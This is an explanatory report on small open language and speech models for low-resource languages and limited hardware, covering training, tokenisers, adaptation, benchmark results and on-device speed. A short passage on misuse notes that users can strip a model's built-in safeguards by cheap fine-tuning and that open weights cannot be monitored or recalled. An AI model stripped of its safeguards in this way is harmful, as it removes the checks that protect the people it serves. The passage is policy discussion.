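# Small open AI models for low-resource languages and constrained hardware: benefits and misuse risks

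## What makes a model small, open and specialised

Small open AI models are language and speech models that anyone can download and run on modest equipment, such as a phone, a laptop or sometimes a circuit board that costs a few dollars. Companies, universities and volunteer groups build many of them for languages that the large commercial assistants handle badly, or for places where the internet is slow, expensive or absent. A model can be small, open or specialised without being the other two, and which of these qualities it has affects who can use it and what harm it could do.

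### Weights, training and running a model

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Tiny Aya, a multilingual model that the Canadian company Cohere released in early 2026, has 3.35 billion parameters and chooses each token from about 262,000 possibilities.

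Developers set a model's weights through training. They start from random values, have the program guess the next token in a real text, measure how wrong the guess was, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cohere's researchers did this over six trillion tokens. This long and costly stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To make it do so, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Cohere published the Tiny Aya base model together with a fine-tuned version for all its languages and three regional versions, including Tiny Aya Earth for Africa and West Asia. Anyone who has the base model can fine-tune it for their own purposes at a small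 fraction of the original cost.

To run a downloaded model, a user needs a file of weights and a program that does the arithmetic. A typical example is *Hy-MT1.5-1.8B-1.25bit* (2026), an offline translator from AngelSlim, a model-compression project at the Chinese company Tencent. The user downloads a 440-megabyte file from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and opens it with llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary processors. AngelSlim also offers an Android app that does the same job. After the download, the phone needs no connection, and the text it translates stays on the device.

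### Degrees of openness

OpenAI keeps the weights of a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol on its own servers. Users send text over the internet and get text back. A model that people can reach only this way is called a hosted model. Its provider can scan requests, charge for them, block an account or withdraw the model.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. It distinguishes this from "open-source", which in science and software means that the code, data and methods are also public. Someone with only the weights can use and alter a model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or inspect the text it was trained on.

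Tiny Aya is open-weight, but it does not meet the open-source standard because some of its training text came from proprietary sources and its use is restricted. According to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base*, anyone who wants to download the model must fill in a form with their name, affiliation and country, and agree to non-commercial use only. Its Creative Commons licence has the same restriction, and users must also follow Cohere's acceptable use policy.

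These conditions restrict law-abiding users more than malicious ones. A firm in northern Nigeria that wanted to sell a farming app built on Tiny Aya would have to negotiate with Cohere's sales team, while someone who wanted to write scam messages could accept the terms and ignore them. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers can seldom enforce such terms, and cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. They conclude that technical access to the weights matters more for governance than the legal terms do. That seems right for misuse, but the terms matter a great deal for benefits, because the people most likely to build useful services are also the most likely to obey them.

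### Size and constrained hardware

The amount of memory a model needs depends largely on its number of parameters. Its size in bytes is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At the common setting of 16 bits, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes before it processes any text. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of language models on Android devices, notes that most flagship phones cannot give an app that much memory. Tiny Aya takes up 6.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 1.7 at 4 bits. "Small" has no official limit, but it mostly means under ten billion parameters. Models in that range can fit on one consumer graphics card, a laptop or a good phone, often after some compression.

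Constrained hardware is any device with little memory, processing power, electricity or connectivity. The term covers a wide range of devices, and the Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, is near the powerful end. *Offline AI Modules* (2026), which tests models for offline use in English and four Nigerian languages, ran three models of roughly two to three billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 gigabytes of memory. Each model took up between 2.3 and 2.6 gigabytes and produced 6 to 7.5 tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads English.

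A microcontroller, the kind of chip that runs a thermostat or a toy, has thousands of times less memory. In *Oído*, Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026) used one that costs five dollars and has eight megabytes of working memory. They write that speech recognition on such chips is in practice limited to single keywords or a fixed list of commands, but their system transcribed unrestricted English faster than people speak it. Even smaller chips have only kilobytes of memory and run on about a thousandth of a watt. *TinyML for Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the auxiliary processor that listens for a wake-up command while the rest of the device sleeps, and fits recognition of 23 keywords and their combinations onto hardware of that class.

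The five-dollar transcriber transcribes only English, the language with the most training material. Fitting a model onto limited hardware and training it in a poorly documented language are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the other.

### Languages with little data

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train models on, however many people speak it. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but very little of what they say or write ends up in training datasets.

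*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of those collections is in African languages. In June 2025 Wikipedia had active editions in 341 languages. Only 53 of them were African, although the continent has more than 2,000 languages, and those 53 editions together had under 5% of the articles. The German edition alone had 4.6%. The African share of web text is even smaller. In FineWeb2, a public collection of more than four billion web documents for training multilingual models, Russian accounts for 13.3%, French for about 7%, and all African languages combined for less than 0.5%. That is at most about 23 million documents, compared with 332 million in French. FineWeb2 also excludes English, so the African share of a typical model's full training data is lower still.

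What little text exists in African languages is concentrated in a few of them. Egyptian Arabic ranks first among African languages on Wikipedia and Moroccan Arabic ranks first in FineWeb2, with Afrikaans second in both. Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous African language, ranks only third or fourth. Azime and colleagues call Hausa "mid-resource", while Fendji (2026), in *Towards Model as a Library*, calls every African language low-resource by any standard measure. These labels are compatible because Azime and colleagues compare Hausa with other African languages, such as Wolof, while Fendji compares it with languages such as French.

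Language models tend to perform worse in languages with little available text. Azime and colleagues compared the amount of FineWeb2 text in 14 African languages with how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, handled each language. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. They caution that 14 languages is a small sample.

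The best hosted models have since closed much of the gap, at least in translation. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) scored many systems out of 100 on the same test sentences, using two other language models as judges. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.2 when translating between English and mostly well-documented languages, and 93.8 between English and 64 lower-resource languages. Gemma4-E2B, a Google model small enough for a phone, fell from 87.8 to 64.1. Both models could reason before answering. The metric is Tencent's own, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the choice of judges is unlikely to explain the difference between a drop of about one point and a drop of about 24. A small model can store less of what it learns, and its performance seems to suffer first in the languages with the least text. This is the main technical reason for building specialised models.

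### Four systems compared

A specialised model is one that developers have trained or adapted for particular languages, tasks or devices. A model can be specialised in one of these respects but not another, so it helps to specify which. Tencent's translation models, for example, only translate, but for a long time they did so badly in most of the world's smaller languages. On the 64 lower-resource languages, paired with Chinese, the smallest model of the previous generation scored 24.4. Its successor of the same size, which Tencent published in November 2026, covers 102 languages instead of 38 and scored 73.5.

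A model built for underserved languages is not necessarily the best one for the language a buyer or ministry needs. Cohere says Tiny Aya deliberately emphasises low-resource languages, and Salamanca and colleagues report that it translates better than Google's slightly larger Gemma3-4B in 46 of 55 languages. But *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) finds that, against other models of up to nine billion parameters, Tiny Aya did best in the languages with the most data and fell behind in those with little or a middling amount. The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement, since the 2026 test includes some, such as Abkhaz and Bhojpuri, that Cohere does not list as covered by Tiny Aya.

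Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is at the opposite extreme from all these models. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot says no open-weight system is larger. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, describes it as a general model for programming, office work and reasoning. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026 under its own licence, according to *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese outlet Phoenix. Anyone may download the weights, but few people can run the model at home because the weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each.

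Fendji proposes small speech models that recognise words from a fixed list and run entirely on the device, so that people with limited literacy can fill in digital forms by voice. In *Hello Afrika!*, Igwegbe, Awojide and colleagues (2025) built a similar model for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. It recognises general commands, numbers and a wake word, and they ran it on a computer, a phone and smaller devices.

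| System | Size | Access to the weights | Built for | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters | Open, under Moonshot's licence | General use | Servers |
| Tiny Aya | 3.35 billion parameters | Open, non-commercial only | General text tasks in 70 languages | A laptop, or a phone after compression |
| Tencent's offline translator | 1.8 billion parameters in 440 MB | Open | Translation among 33 languages | Ordinary phones |
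| Spoken-word recogniser | Small enough for a phone or simpler device | Open or closed, as its maker chooses | A fixed list of words | The device itself |

Kimi K3 is open but not small or specialised. A recogniser can be small and specialised but not open, since a manufacturer can build one into a product and publish nothing, as phone and smart speaker makers commonly do with wake-word detectors. Microsoft Translator is specialised but hosted. Only Tiny Aya and the offline translator are small, open and specialised, and only Tiny Aya will write new text on request, including essays and threatening letters.

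### Two claims about small open models

Supporters of these models claim that they widen access to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A model that runs on a phone works without a signal, costs nothing per question and keeps questions private. But if, as the translation scores above suggest, a hosted model now handles a language better than any model that fits on a phone, the case for the phone model depends much less on quality than on connectivity, price, privacy and local control. It also requires evidence that people use these models and benefit from them, which benchmarks cannot provide.

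The opposing claim is that making such models available weakens control over dangerous uses of AI. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use and cut off a user who abuses it, but nobody can do either with open weights, or recall them once they have spread. Özcan and colleagues add that users can remove a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it at minimal cost, and sometimes weaken them by accident. Small size makes control harder in one way, because a person can run the model on a laptop, without a data centre that a government could regulate.

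Small size also limits the damage a model can do, since smaller models are generally less capable. Özcan and colleagues tie the gravest risks to very capable models and warn against applying one rule to all open-weight models, because even among the ten most popular open text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. A model that only recognises Kinyarwanda numbers cannot help anyone write malicious software, even if its weights are open. The test for any release is its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. General models that fit on a laptop are the hard cases, because people can run them unmonitored and they improve every year.

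## Adapting a small model to a little-spoken language

How developers add a new language to a small model depends mainly on how much text exists in that language. *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), sorts languages by how many words each has in FineWeb2. Below five million words, the researchers see no way to teach a model the language directly. Instead, they translate the user's question into English, have a model that works well in English answer it, and translate the answer back. For Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, this gave about 14% better accuracy than questioning the model in Inuktitut. Between five million and two billion words, they train an existing multilingual model further. Languages with more than two billion words usually need only light fine-tuning. Most projects for underserved languages fall in or near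 the middle band, where some developers adapt an existing model and others train one from scratch.

### Tokenisers and the price of a sentence

Every language model needs a tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build it before training, using byte-pair encoding. A program starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words in the sample end up as single tokens, while words from a language that hardly appears there stay split into several tokens.

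The Kazakh sentence "Біз кітаптарымыздан үйренеміз" means "we learn from our books". Kazakh often uses word endings where English uses separate words, so the long middle word consists of "book" followed by endings for the plural, "our" and "from". A tokeniser built on Kazakh text might split the sentence into six tokens: Біз, кітап, тарымыз, дан, үйрен and еміз. Tukenov (2026) reports in *SozKZ* that multilingual tokenisers need two to three times as many tokens per Kazakh word as a dedicated one. At that rate, they would need 12 to 18 tokens for this sentence. A byte-level tokeniser that had learned no merges for Cyrillic would need 56, because each of the 27 letters takes two bytes and each of the two spaces takes one.

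Providers of hosted models generally charge by the token, so the Kazakh speaker pays two or three times as much for the same sentence. On the user's own device, the extra tokens take more time and battery power, because the model does a full round of arithmetic for each token it writes. A Raspberry Pi that produces six tokens a second would take one second to write the sentence with the Kazakh tokeniser and two to three seconds with the other.

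Extra tokens also fill up a model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. For Tukenov's largest model, the limit is 2,048. At two tokens per word, as in the example, that is about a thousand words. At four to six tokens per word, it is between 340 and 510, which may be too few for a health leaflet and a question about it. Developers can lengthen the window afterwards. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a project on reasoning in many languages, extended Tiny Aya's window from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000 with additional training. But longer texts need more memory, which small devices lack.

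For Tiny Aya, Salamanca and colleagues tried to make the tokeniser fairer by changing the sample. They gave each language *i* a share of

w(i) = d(i) × b(i) / Σ d(n) × b(n)

where *d* reflects how much text the language has, *b* is a weight for its group of languages with the same family and script, and the sum runs over all languages. If one language has nine times as much text as another but its group gets a third of the weight, its lead in the sample shrinks from nine to one to three to one. The resulting tokeniser needs the fewest tokens per character, or close to the fewest, in most of the scripts on which Salamanca and colleagues compared it with three other small models. It does especially well in Khmer, Telugu, Gujarati and Ge'ez, the script of Amharic.

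A vocabulary that serves 70 languages takes up a large share of a small model's parameters, however. Tiny Aya stores 2,048 numbers for each of its 262,000 tokens, or about half a billion parameters, nearly one in six of its total. A model for a single language can use a much smaller vocabulary, but even that takes up a large share of the smallest models. In Tukenov's 50-million-parameter model, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens accounts for more than half of the parameters.

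Some programs work without a tokeniser. CommonLingua, which the mobile industry association GSMA and the French company Pleias launched to tell 61 African languages apart, reads raw bytes, so it handles Latin, Arabic, Ethiopic and other scripts the same way. This suits sorting web text by language, which is the first step in building any training corpus. A model that wrote text one byte at a time, however, would need even more steps per word than one with a poor tokeniser.

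### Starting from nothing

A developer who trains a model from scratch controls its tokeniser, training text and design, but has to find all the text. Tukenov, an independent researcher, gathered 28.4 million Kazakh documents from 18 sources and discarded slightly more than half as duplicates, fragments or text in other languages, which left about nine billion tokens. The four SozKZ models, with 50 million to about 600 million parameters, were each trained on one pass through that text. For the largest, Tukenov rented eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together processed 577,000 tokens a second. At that speed the run takes less than four and a half hours, and at $3 an hour per chip it would cost about $100.

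So the limit on such a project is the supply of good text, not money. A common rule of thumb from research on English is to use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. By that rule, nine billion tokens are enough for a model of 450 million parameters, but a model the size of Tiny Aya would need about 67 billion. Tukenov could not readily find more good Kazakh text, and far less exists in Chichewa or isiNdebele.

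The results are modest. On 7,111 multiple-choice questions about Kazakh culture, where guessing gives 25%, the largest SozKZ model scored 30.3%. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a slightly smaller general-purpose Chinese model, scored 31.5%. On reading comprehension, where guessing also gives 25%, SozKZ scored 27.0%. Its only clear lead was in sorting texts into seven topics, where it scored 25.5% and Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored 20.1%.

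Tukenov credits the Kazakh tokeniser for this lead. But all four SozKZ models scored exactly 25.5%, although the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. Identical scores would be unlikely if the models were telling topics apart, but unsurprising if each one gave nearly every text the same label. Counting the answers by label would show which explanation is right. Without that count, the topic score is poor evidence for dedicated models.

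*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of only 125 million parameters, trained at the University of Cape Town for all eleven official written languages of South Africa. Training took 27 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips. Afrikaans and English make up 84% of the 3.8 billion training tokens, while isiNdebele has about 820,000, roughly the length of a few novels. The team tried limiting Afrikaans and English to a quarter each, but the model then did worse on later tasks, so they returned to the original mixture. Discarding some of the already limited text apparently did more harm than the imbalance.

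MzansiLM is useful mainly as a base to fine-tune for single tasks. In one test, models turned database entries into isiXhosa sentences, and a metric called BLEU measured how closely the wording matched a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The base model scored zero. After fine-tuning on 3,859 examples of that task, it scored 20.65, compared with 16.8 for mT5-base, which is more than four times its size, and 8.9 for the 13-billion-parameter Aya-101. A version tuned on many tasks at once also scored zero. Even the best MzansiLM version was well behind the larger models at writing isiXhosa headlines, and MzansiLM did about as well as guessing on reasoning questions with a few worked examples in the prompt.

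The South African company Lelapa AI released InkubaLM, the forerunner of these African models, in 2024. It has 0.4 billion parameters and covers isiZulu, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili. Lombard and colleagues say that it matched or beat Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two tests in African languages. They add that many large models score no better than chance on the suite those tests come from, so matching Llama 3 there may not mean much.

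Vambo AI, another South African company, released a larger model called MORENA in October 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters and covers 12 African languages as well as English and French. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), co-founder Isheanesu Misi describes it as the largest open African model trained from scratch and says that it outperforms a Google model eight times its size "on African text modeling". The claim about size looks doubtful, or at least depends on what counts as an African model, because *Aura-2B*, also trained from scratch, has 1.8 billion parameters and covers 37 African languages. The Google comparison is about text modelling, which normally means predicting the next token. A model can do that well and still be bad at answering questions. Vambo AI recommends that users fine-tune MORENA for their own purposes.

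### Building on an existing model

Continued pretraining saves most of that effort. The developer takes a base model that has already learned facts and some reasoning from other languages, and trains it further on raw text in the new language. Zamir and colleagues did this for Chichewa, the main local language of Malawi, and for Māori.

To find which existing tools handled Chichewa best, they had each candidate translate 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, then compared the results with the originals. Google's Gemma 3 did better than Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, so they chose it as the base model. Microsoft's own Azure Translator did best among the translation systems. They then assembled the training text from three equal parts: Chichewa web pages, English educational pages translated with Azure, and educational pages in the original English. They had first used a large language model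 to clean up the source text for all three. The mixture totalled 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. Tukenov's Kazakh corpus is about twenty times the size of the Chichewa mixture.

The English text is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Princeton did the same with *Lugha-Llama*, an eight-billion-parameter model for African languages, training versions further on text that was 40% English. In Zamir and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came from the real Chichewa text. The four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 40.0 out of 100 on Chichewa tasks. Training on untouched Chichewa web text alone raised this to 48.8, tidying the text and adding English raised it to 49.6, and adding the machine-translated pages raised it to 51.8.

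After that they fine-tuned the model on instructions in Chichewa and English, and then merged it with Google's own instruction-following version of Gemma 3. Merging means combining two models by arithmetic on their weights. If G is the original base model, I is Google's instruction-following version and E is the Chichewa expert, each weight in the merged model is

M = G + α(I − G) + β(E − G)

Each bracket is the change made by one round of training, and α and β set how much of each change to keep. If one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in Google's version and 0.40 in the Chichewa expert, and α and β are both one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.48. The method needs no further training, and it works because all three models started from the same weights. On twelve Chichewa tests, the merged model averaged 50.9, while Google's instruction-following version of the same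 size averaged 36.9.

### Tiny Aya and its regional versions

Cohere also trained Tiny Aya from scratch, but at a scale no single-language project could match. By a standard estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters and was trained on six trillion tokens, which makes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly 4,000 times as many as for the largest SozKZ model. Cohere used 256 H100 chips. The training data included text in 70 languages, from public and proprietary sources, and computer code, which Salamanca and colleagues added because earlier research had found that it also helps with ordinary language. They filtered the text by language and quality, gave the smaller languages extra weight, and towards the end of training switched to a mixture with more of the best text and some instructions in every language.

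Few of the 70 languages have enough example questions with good answers for fine-tuning, so Cohere generated them. It translated existing questions with whichever of two systems did better in each language, and had a large model rewrite some of them to sound more natural or refer to local things. Three much larger models (Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's own Command A) then each wrote an answer in the target language, and Command A compared the three answers and combined their best parts into one.

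Training a small model on the output of larger ones in this way is called distillation. It can supply examples in languages where people have written none, but it also passes on the larger models' weaknesses. If all three write clumsy Wolof, a combination of their answers is unlikely to be much better, and the small model learns from that combination.

Cohere then fine-tuned the base model four times. One version used examples from all regions. Of the other three, one concentrated on Africa, West Asia and Europe, one on South Asia, and one on the Asia-Pacific region, West Asia and Europe. Each run took less than a day on 16 chips. The regional models improved in their own languages but became less reliable at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, so Cohere merged each of them with the all-regions model. The gain from specialising was largest in translation from English, where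 it averaged 5.5 points for South Asian languages and 1.7 for African ones on chrF, a 100-point measure of matching character sequences. None of the versions covers an Indigenous language of the Americas.

Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya Global, the version for all regions, with other open models of three to four billion parameters. The last column shows a Chinese model released a few weeks after Tiny Aya.

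| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Translation from English, 66 languages (chrF) | 43.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| School mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| School mathematics, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Factual knowledge, 42 languages | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages | 45.1 | 48.9 | 56.9 |

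Tiny Aya's scores also vary less between languages. On the open-ended questions, the standard deviation across languages was 6.2 points, compared with 24.9 for Gemma3-4B. A model can have a high average score and still be useless in some languages, so the narrower spread may matter more than the higher mean to speakers of smaller languages.

### Why a grammar test gave a different picture

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* is the October 2026 study in which Tiny Aya fell behind outside the best-resourced languages. It tests models in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ in one ending, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. Tiny Aya's base model scored 97.6% in the seven languages with the most web text, 88.0% in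 the next group, 74.1% in the middle group and 62.1% in the languages with the least.

The languages in each group explain most of the apparent contradiction. The bottom group contains 36, including Gothic, Hittite, Warlpiri and Komi, and only Wolof is among the 70 that Cohere lists for Tiny Aya. In the middle group, Tiny Aya covers four of 20. Salamanca and colleagues mostly measured how evenly the model performs across the languages it was meant to cover, while the grammar study tested it on a list that someone else drew up for another purpose.

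The scores for individual languages partly fit this explanation. In Estonian, Latvian and Slovak, all of which Tiny Aya covers, it scored 91.5%, 93.7% and 94.3%, between one and three points higher in each than the slightly larger Gemma 3 4B. In Icelandic, which it does not cover, it scored 69.5%, while even the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 82.7%. Hindi is an exception. Tiny Aya covers it, and one of the regional versions specialises in South Asian languages, yet the base model got only 67.0% of 1,447 Hindi pairs right, compared with 98.6% for Gemma 3 4B. The Bengali result is similar, though it is based on only 21 pairs. Coverage cannot explain these results, and the cause is unclear.

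The two studies also measure different abilities. Agreement between subject and verb is a small part of grammar, and a model can write an acceptable answer or translation even if it is unreliable on rare endings. Fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions usually damages its grammar, most of all in languages with little data. Cohere's Tiny Aya lost 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy this way, the least of the six model families in the study, while the largest Gemma 4 model lost 30.9%. This result favors Cohere's method, though the study does not show which part of the training is responsible. A developer who plans to adapt a model to a small language should probably test both the base and chat versions before choosing.

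### Speech recognition in 19 African languages

The strongest evidence for small specialised models comes from speech. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people describing pictures in their own words in 19 African languages, with 25 to 190 hours of training material for each language. They measured each system's word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, as a percentage of the words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words.

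The general model in the comparison, Omnilingual-7B, has seven billion parameters, and its original training included all 19 languages. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned much smaller models on the recordings, one language at a time.

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the recordings | Average word error rate | Speed and memory on one processor thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual-7B | 7 billion | No | 52.3% | Too large for most local use |
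| Whisper-Tiny | 38 million | Yes | 44.8% | Faster than speech |
| Whisper-Small | 242 million | Yes | 38.3% | Faster than speech |
| MMS-300M | 300 million | Yes | 36.2% | Faster than speech |
| Omnilingual, simple decoder | 300 million | Yes | 35.0% | About 4 times faster than speech, 3.2 GB |
| Omnilingual, language-model decoder | 1.6 billion | Yes | 31.5% | 4 to 5 times slower than speech, 10.5 GB |

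The two Omnilingual models at the bottom of the table use the same component to analyse sound but differ in how they turn the result into text. One has a simple decoder, which assigns at most one token to each short slice of sound. The other has a language-model decoder, which produces the transcript one token at a time, based partly on the tokens it has already produced. This makes it more accurate, but much too slow to keep up with a speaker on an ordinary processor. All the other fine-tuned models in the table kept up and used between 1.0 and 3.2 gigabytes of memory.

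Here too, results varied widely between languages. In Luganda, MMS-300M reached an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 31.9% for the seven-billion-parameter model. In Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, no fine-tuned model had an error rate below 69%. In Lingala, fine-tuning brought no benefit, because an older general model with one billion parameters already did slightly better than all the fine-tuned ones. An average error rate of 36% still means roughly one mistake for every three words, which Olufemi and colleagues consider too high for uses such as healthcare without further checks.

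Native speakers who reviewed the output found that the Whisper models sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase. In one Soga recording, Whisper-Tiny transcribed the beginning correctly and then wrote "emiti" more than a hundred times. Such loops affected 1.2% of Whisper-Tiny's transcripts. The models with simple decoders almost never did this, and a reader can often still understand the text despite their typical mistakes, such as splitting a word in two.

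There seems to be no good substitute for recordings in the language itself. Olufemi and colleagues held out each of seven languages in turn, fine-tuned a model on the other 18, and tested it on the held-out language. The model always did worse than before fine-tuning, by 6 to 47 points. Giving a seven-billion-parameter model ten transcribed examples helped, but it still scored 19 points below the small models that had trained on the language. A single model trained on all 19 languages was only about one point worse on average than separate models for each, which makes it a good choice for an organisation that has to maintain the software.

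### Specialisation against scale

On the speech recordings, a small fine-tuned model had an error rate about 16 points lower than a model with more than twenty times as many parameters. Some developers conclude from results like these that specialisation beats scale, but the small models had been trained on the same kind of recordings used in the test. When Olufemi and colleagues tested six of the languages on recordings of people reading aloud, Omnilingual-7B did better, with an error rate of 31.4% against 42.0% for the best fine-tuned model, which had made fewer errors before fine-tuning. The small models had specialised in a way of speaking as well as in a language. That suits a voice assistant, but the advantage probably would not carry over to news broadcasts.

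Zamir and colleagues report that their four-billion-parameter Chichewa model scored one point higher on average than Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but the difference varied widely by task. The small model was ahead by about four points in translation from English into Chichewa and by nearly 12 in choosing plausible causes and effects. It was behind by nine points in general knowledge, nearly 16 in hard science questions and nine in mathematics. When another language model compared free-form answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, it preferred the 27-billion-parameter model to the small one in 53% of cases and GPT-4o in 70%.

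That pattern makes sense because a few hundred million tokens can teach a model how Chichewa works but contain little chemistry, and a small model has less room to store what they do contain. A specialised small model seems to do better than a larger one where the larger model's main problem is the language itself, and worse where the task also needs facts or several steps of reasoning. Tiny Aya roughly fits this, with good scores in translation and weak ones in factual knowledge. Its mathematics score in African languages is more than twice Gemma3-4B's. This is consistent with the pattern, even though mathematics takes reasoning, because the test uses school word problems, which a model cannot solve if it cannot follow the wording.

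A developer can have both specialisation and scale. The 12-billion-parameter version of the Chichewa model averaged 55.5, nearly five points more than the small one, and the most accurate of the fine-tuned speech models was also the largest. The comparisons that favour small models set a specialised small model against an unspecialised large one. That is the right comparison for someone whose hardware can't run the large model, but not for a ministry that can pay for servers and so could use a specialised large model.

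General models also keep improving. On the African mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B scored about 6% and its successor nearly 21%. Tiny Aya was still far ahead with 39%, but another gain or two of that size would close the gap. The strongest hosted model in Zamir and colleagues' comparison was GPT-4o, from 2024, and Tencent's translation scores suggest that hosted models now perform much more evenly across languages. On quality alone, the case for specialised models is therefore strongest for speech.

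### How far to trust translated tests

Many of these scores come from tests translated from English, often by machine. Nine of the twelve tests behind the Chichewa average are machine translations. Zamir and colleagues also trained their model partly on machine-translated text, so it may do better on translated questions than on questions a Malawian would write. The problem is more definite for Tiny Aya, because Salamanca and colleagues translated the open-ended questions with the same two systems they had used for its fine-tuning examples. That test therefore partly measures familiarity with the style of those systems. Another language model then graded the answers.

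People translated three of the Chichewa tests, which removes some of the doubt about the results. On those tests, the specialised model still did much better than Gemma 3 of the same size, scoring 55% instead of 29% in reading comprehension, for example. It narrowly beat the 27-billion-parameter model in reading comprehension and translation but clearly lost to it in general knowledge. The gain from adaptation is therefore real, but the claim that a small model outperforms one nearly seven times its size depends largely on the machine-translated tests. Tiny Aya's lead in mathematics in African languages is also well supported, because native speakers had checked those questions.

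Even a perfect translation of a test keeps the original content. One prompt in Cohere's translated tests asks how to write a Python program that downloads a language model, which is not what most Wolof speakers need from a phone. Tiny Aya's advantage is smaller on questions about local life. On a test of everyday etiquette in 75 countries, the best of its four versions beat Gemma3-4B in 39. Cohere chose the best version separately for each country, so four models as good as Gemma3-4B would have won far more often. On a set of everyday questions about 16 countries and regions, with prompts in the local languages, Tiny Aya came out ahead in eight. The largest gains included Hausa in Nigeria and Amharic in Ethiopia, two of the languages it was built to serve.

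## Running a model on phones and embedded devices

A model that handles Hausa well is little help to someone whose phone lacks the memory to run it or takes a minute to write each sentence. Whether a small device can run a model depends on how much memory it has, how fast its processor can read that memory, how much power it can draw and how much heat it can get rid of.

### Memory, bandwidth, power and heat

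The weights need parameters × bits per weight / 8 bytes of memory, and a second formula sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second, at most = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can fetch from memory per second. It limits how fast an ordinary language model generates text because the model uses nearly all its weights for every token. The weights do not fit in the small, fast memory inside the processor, so the processor has to fetch them again for each token.

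A good phone can read roughly 50 gigabytes a second, and a Raspberry Pi 5 about 17. For Tiny Aya, the two formulas give these figures:

| | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 6.7 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Most tokens per second, phone | 7.5 | 30 |
| Most tokens per second, Raspberry Pi 5 | 2.5 | 10 |

A model that generates thirty tokens a second produces English text faster than people read it, but it produces only five to seven words a second in a language where the tokeniser needs four to six tokens per word.

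The speed formula predicts speeds well on weak devices. For the models that *Offline AI Modules* ran on a Raspberry Pi, it gives a ceiling of about 6.5 to 7.4 tokens a second, close to the measured speeds. On stronger machines, arithmetic can limit speed instead. *Hy-MT2-1.8B*, litert-community's page for developers who use Google's on-device software, gives speeds for a 1.82-gigabyte Tencent translation model on an Apple M4 Max computer. The graphics processor generated 106 tokens a second and the main processor 34, although both read the same memory.

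A model processes a prompt much faster than it generates text. The same graphics processor took in a prompt at about 2,000 tokens a second, because it can apply each weight it fetches to many tokens at once. A phone can therefore process a long health leaflet fairly quickly but may be slow to translate it.

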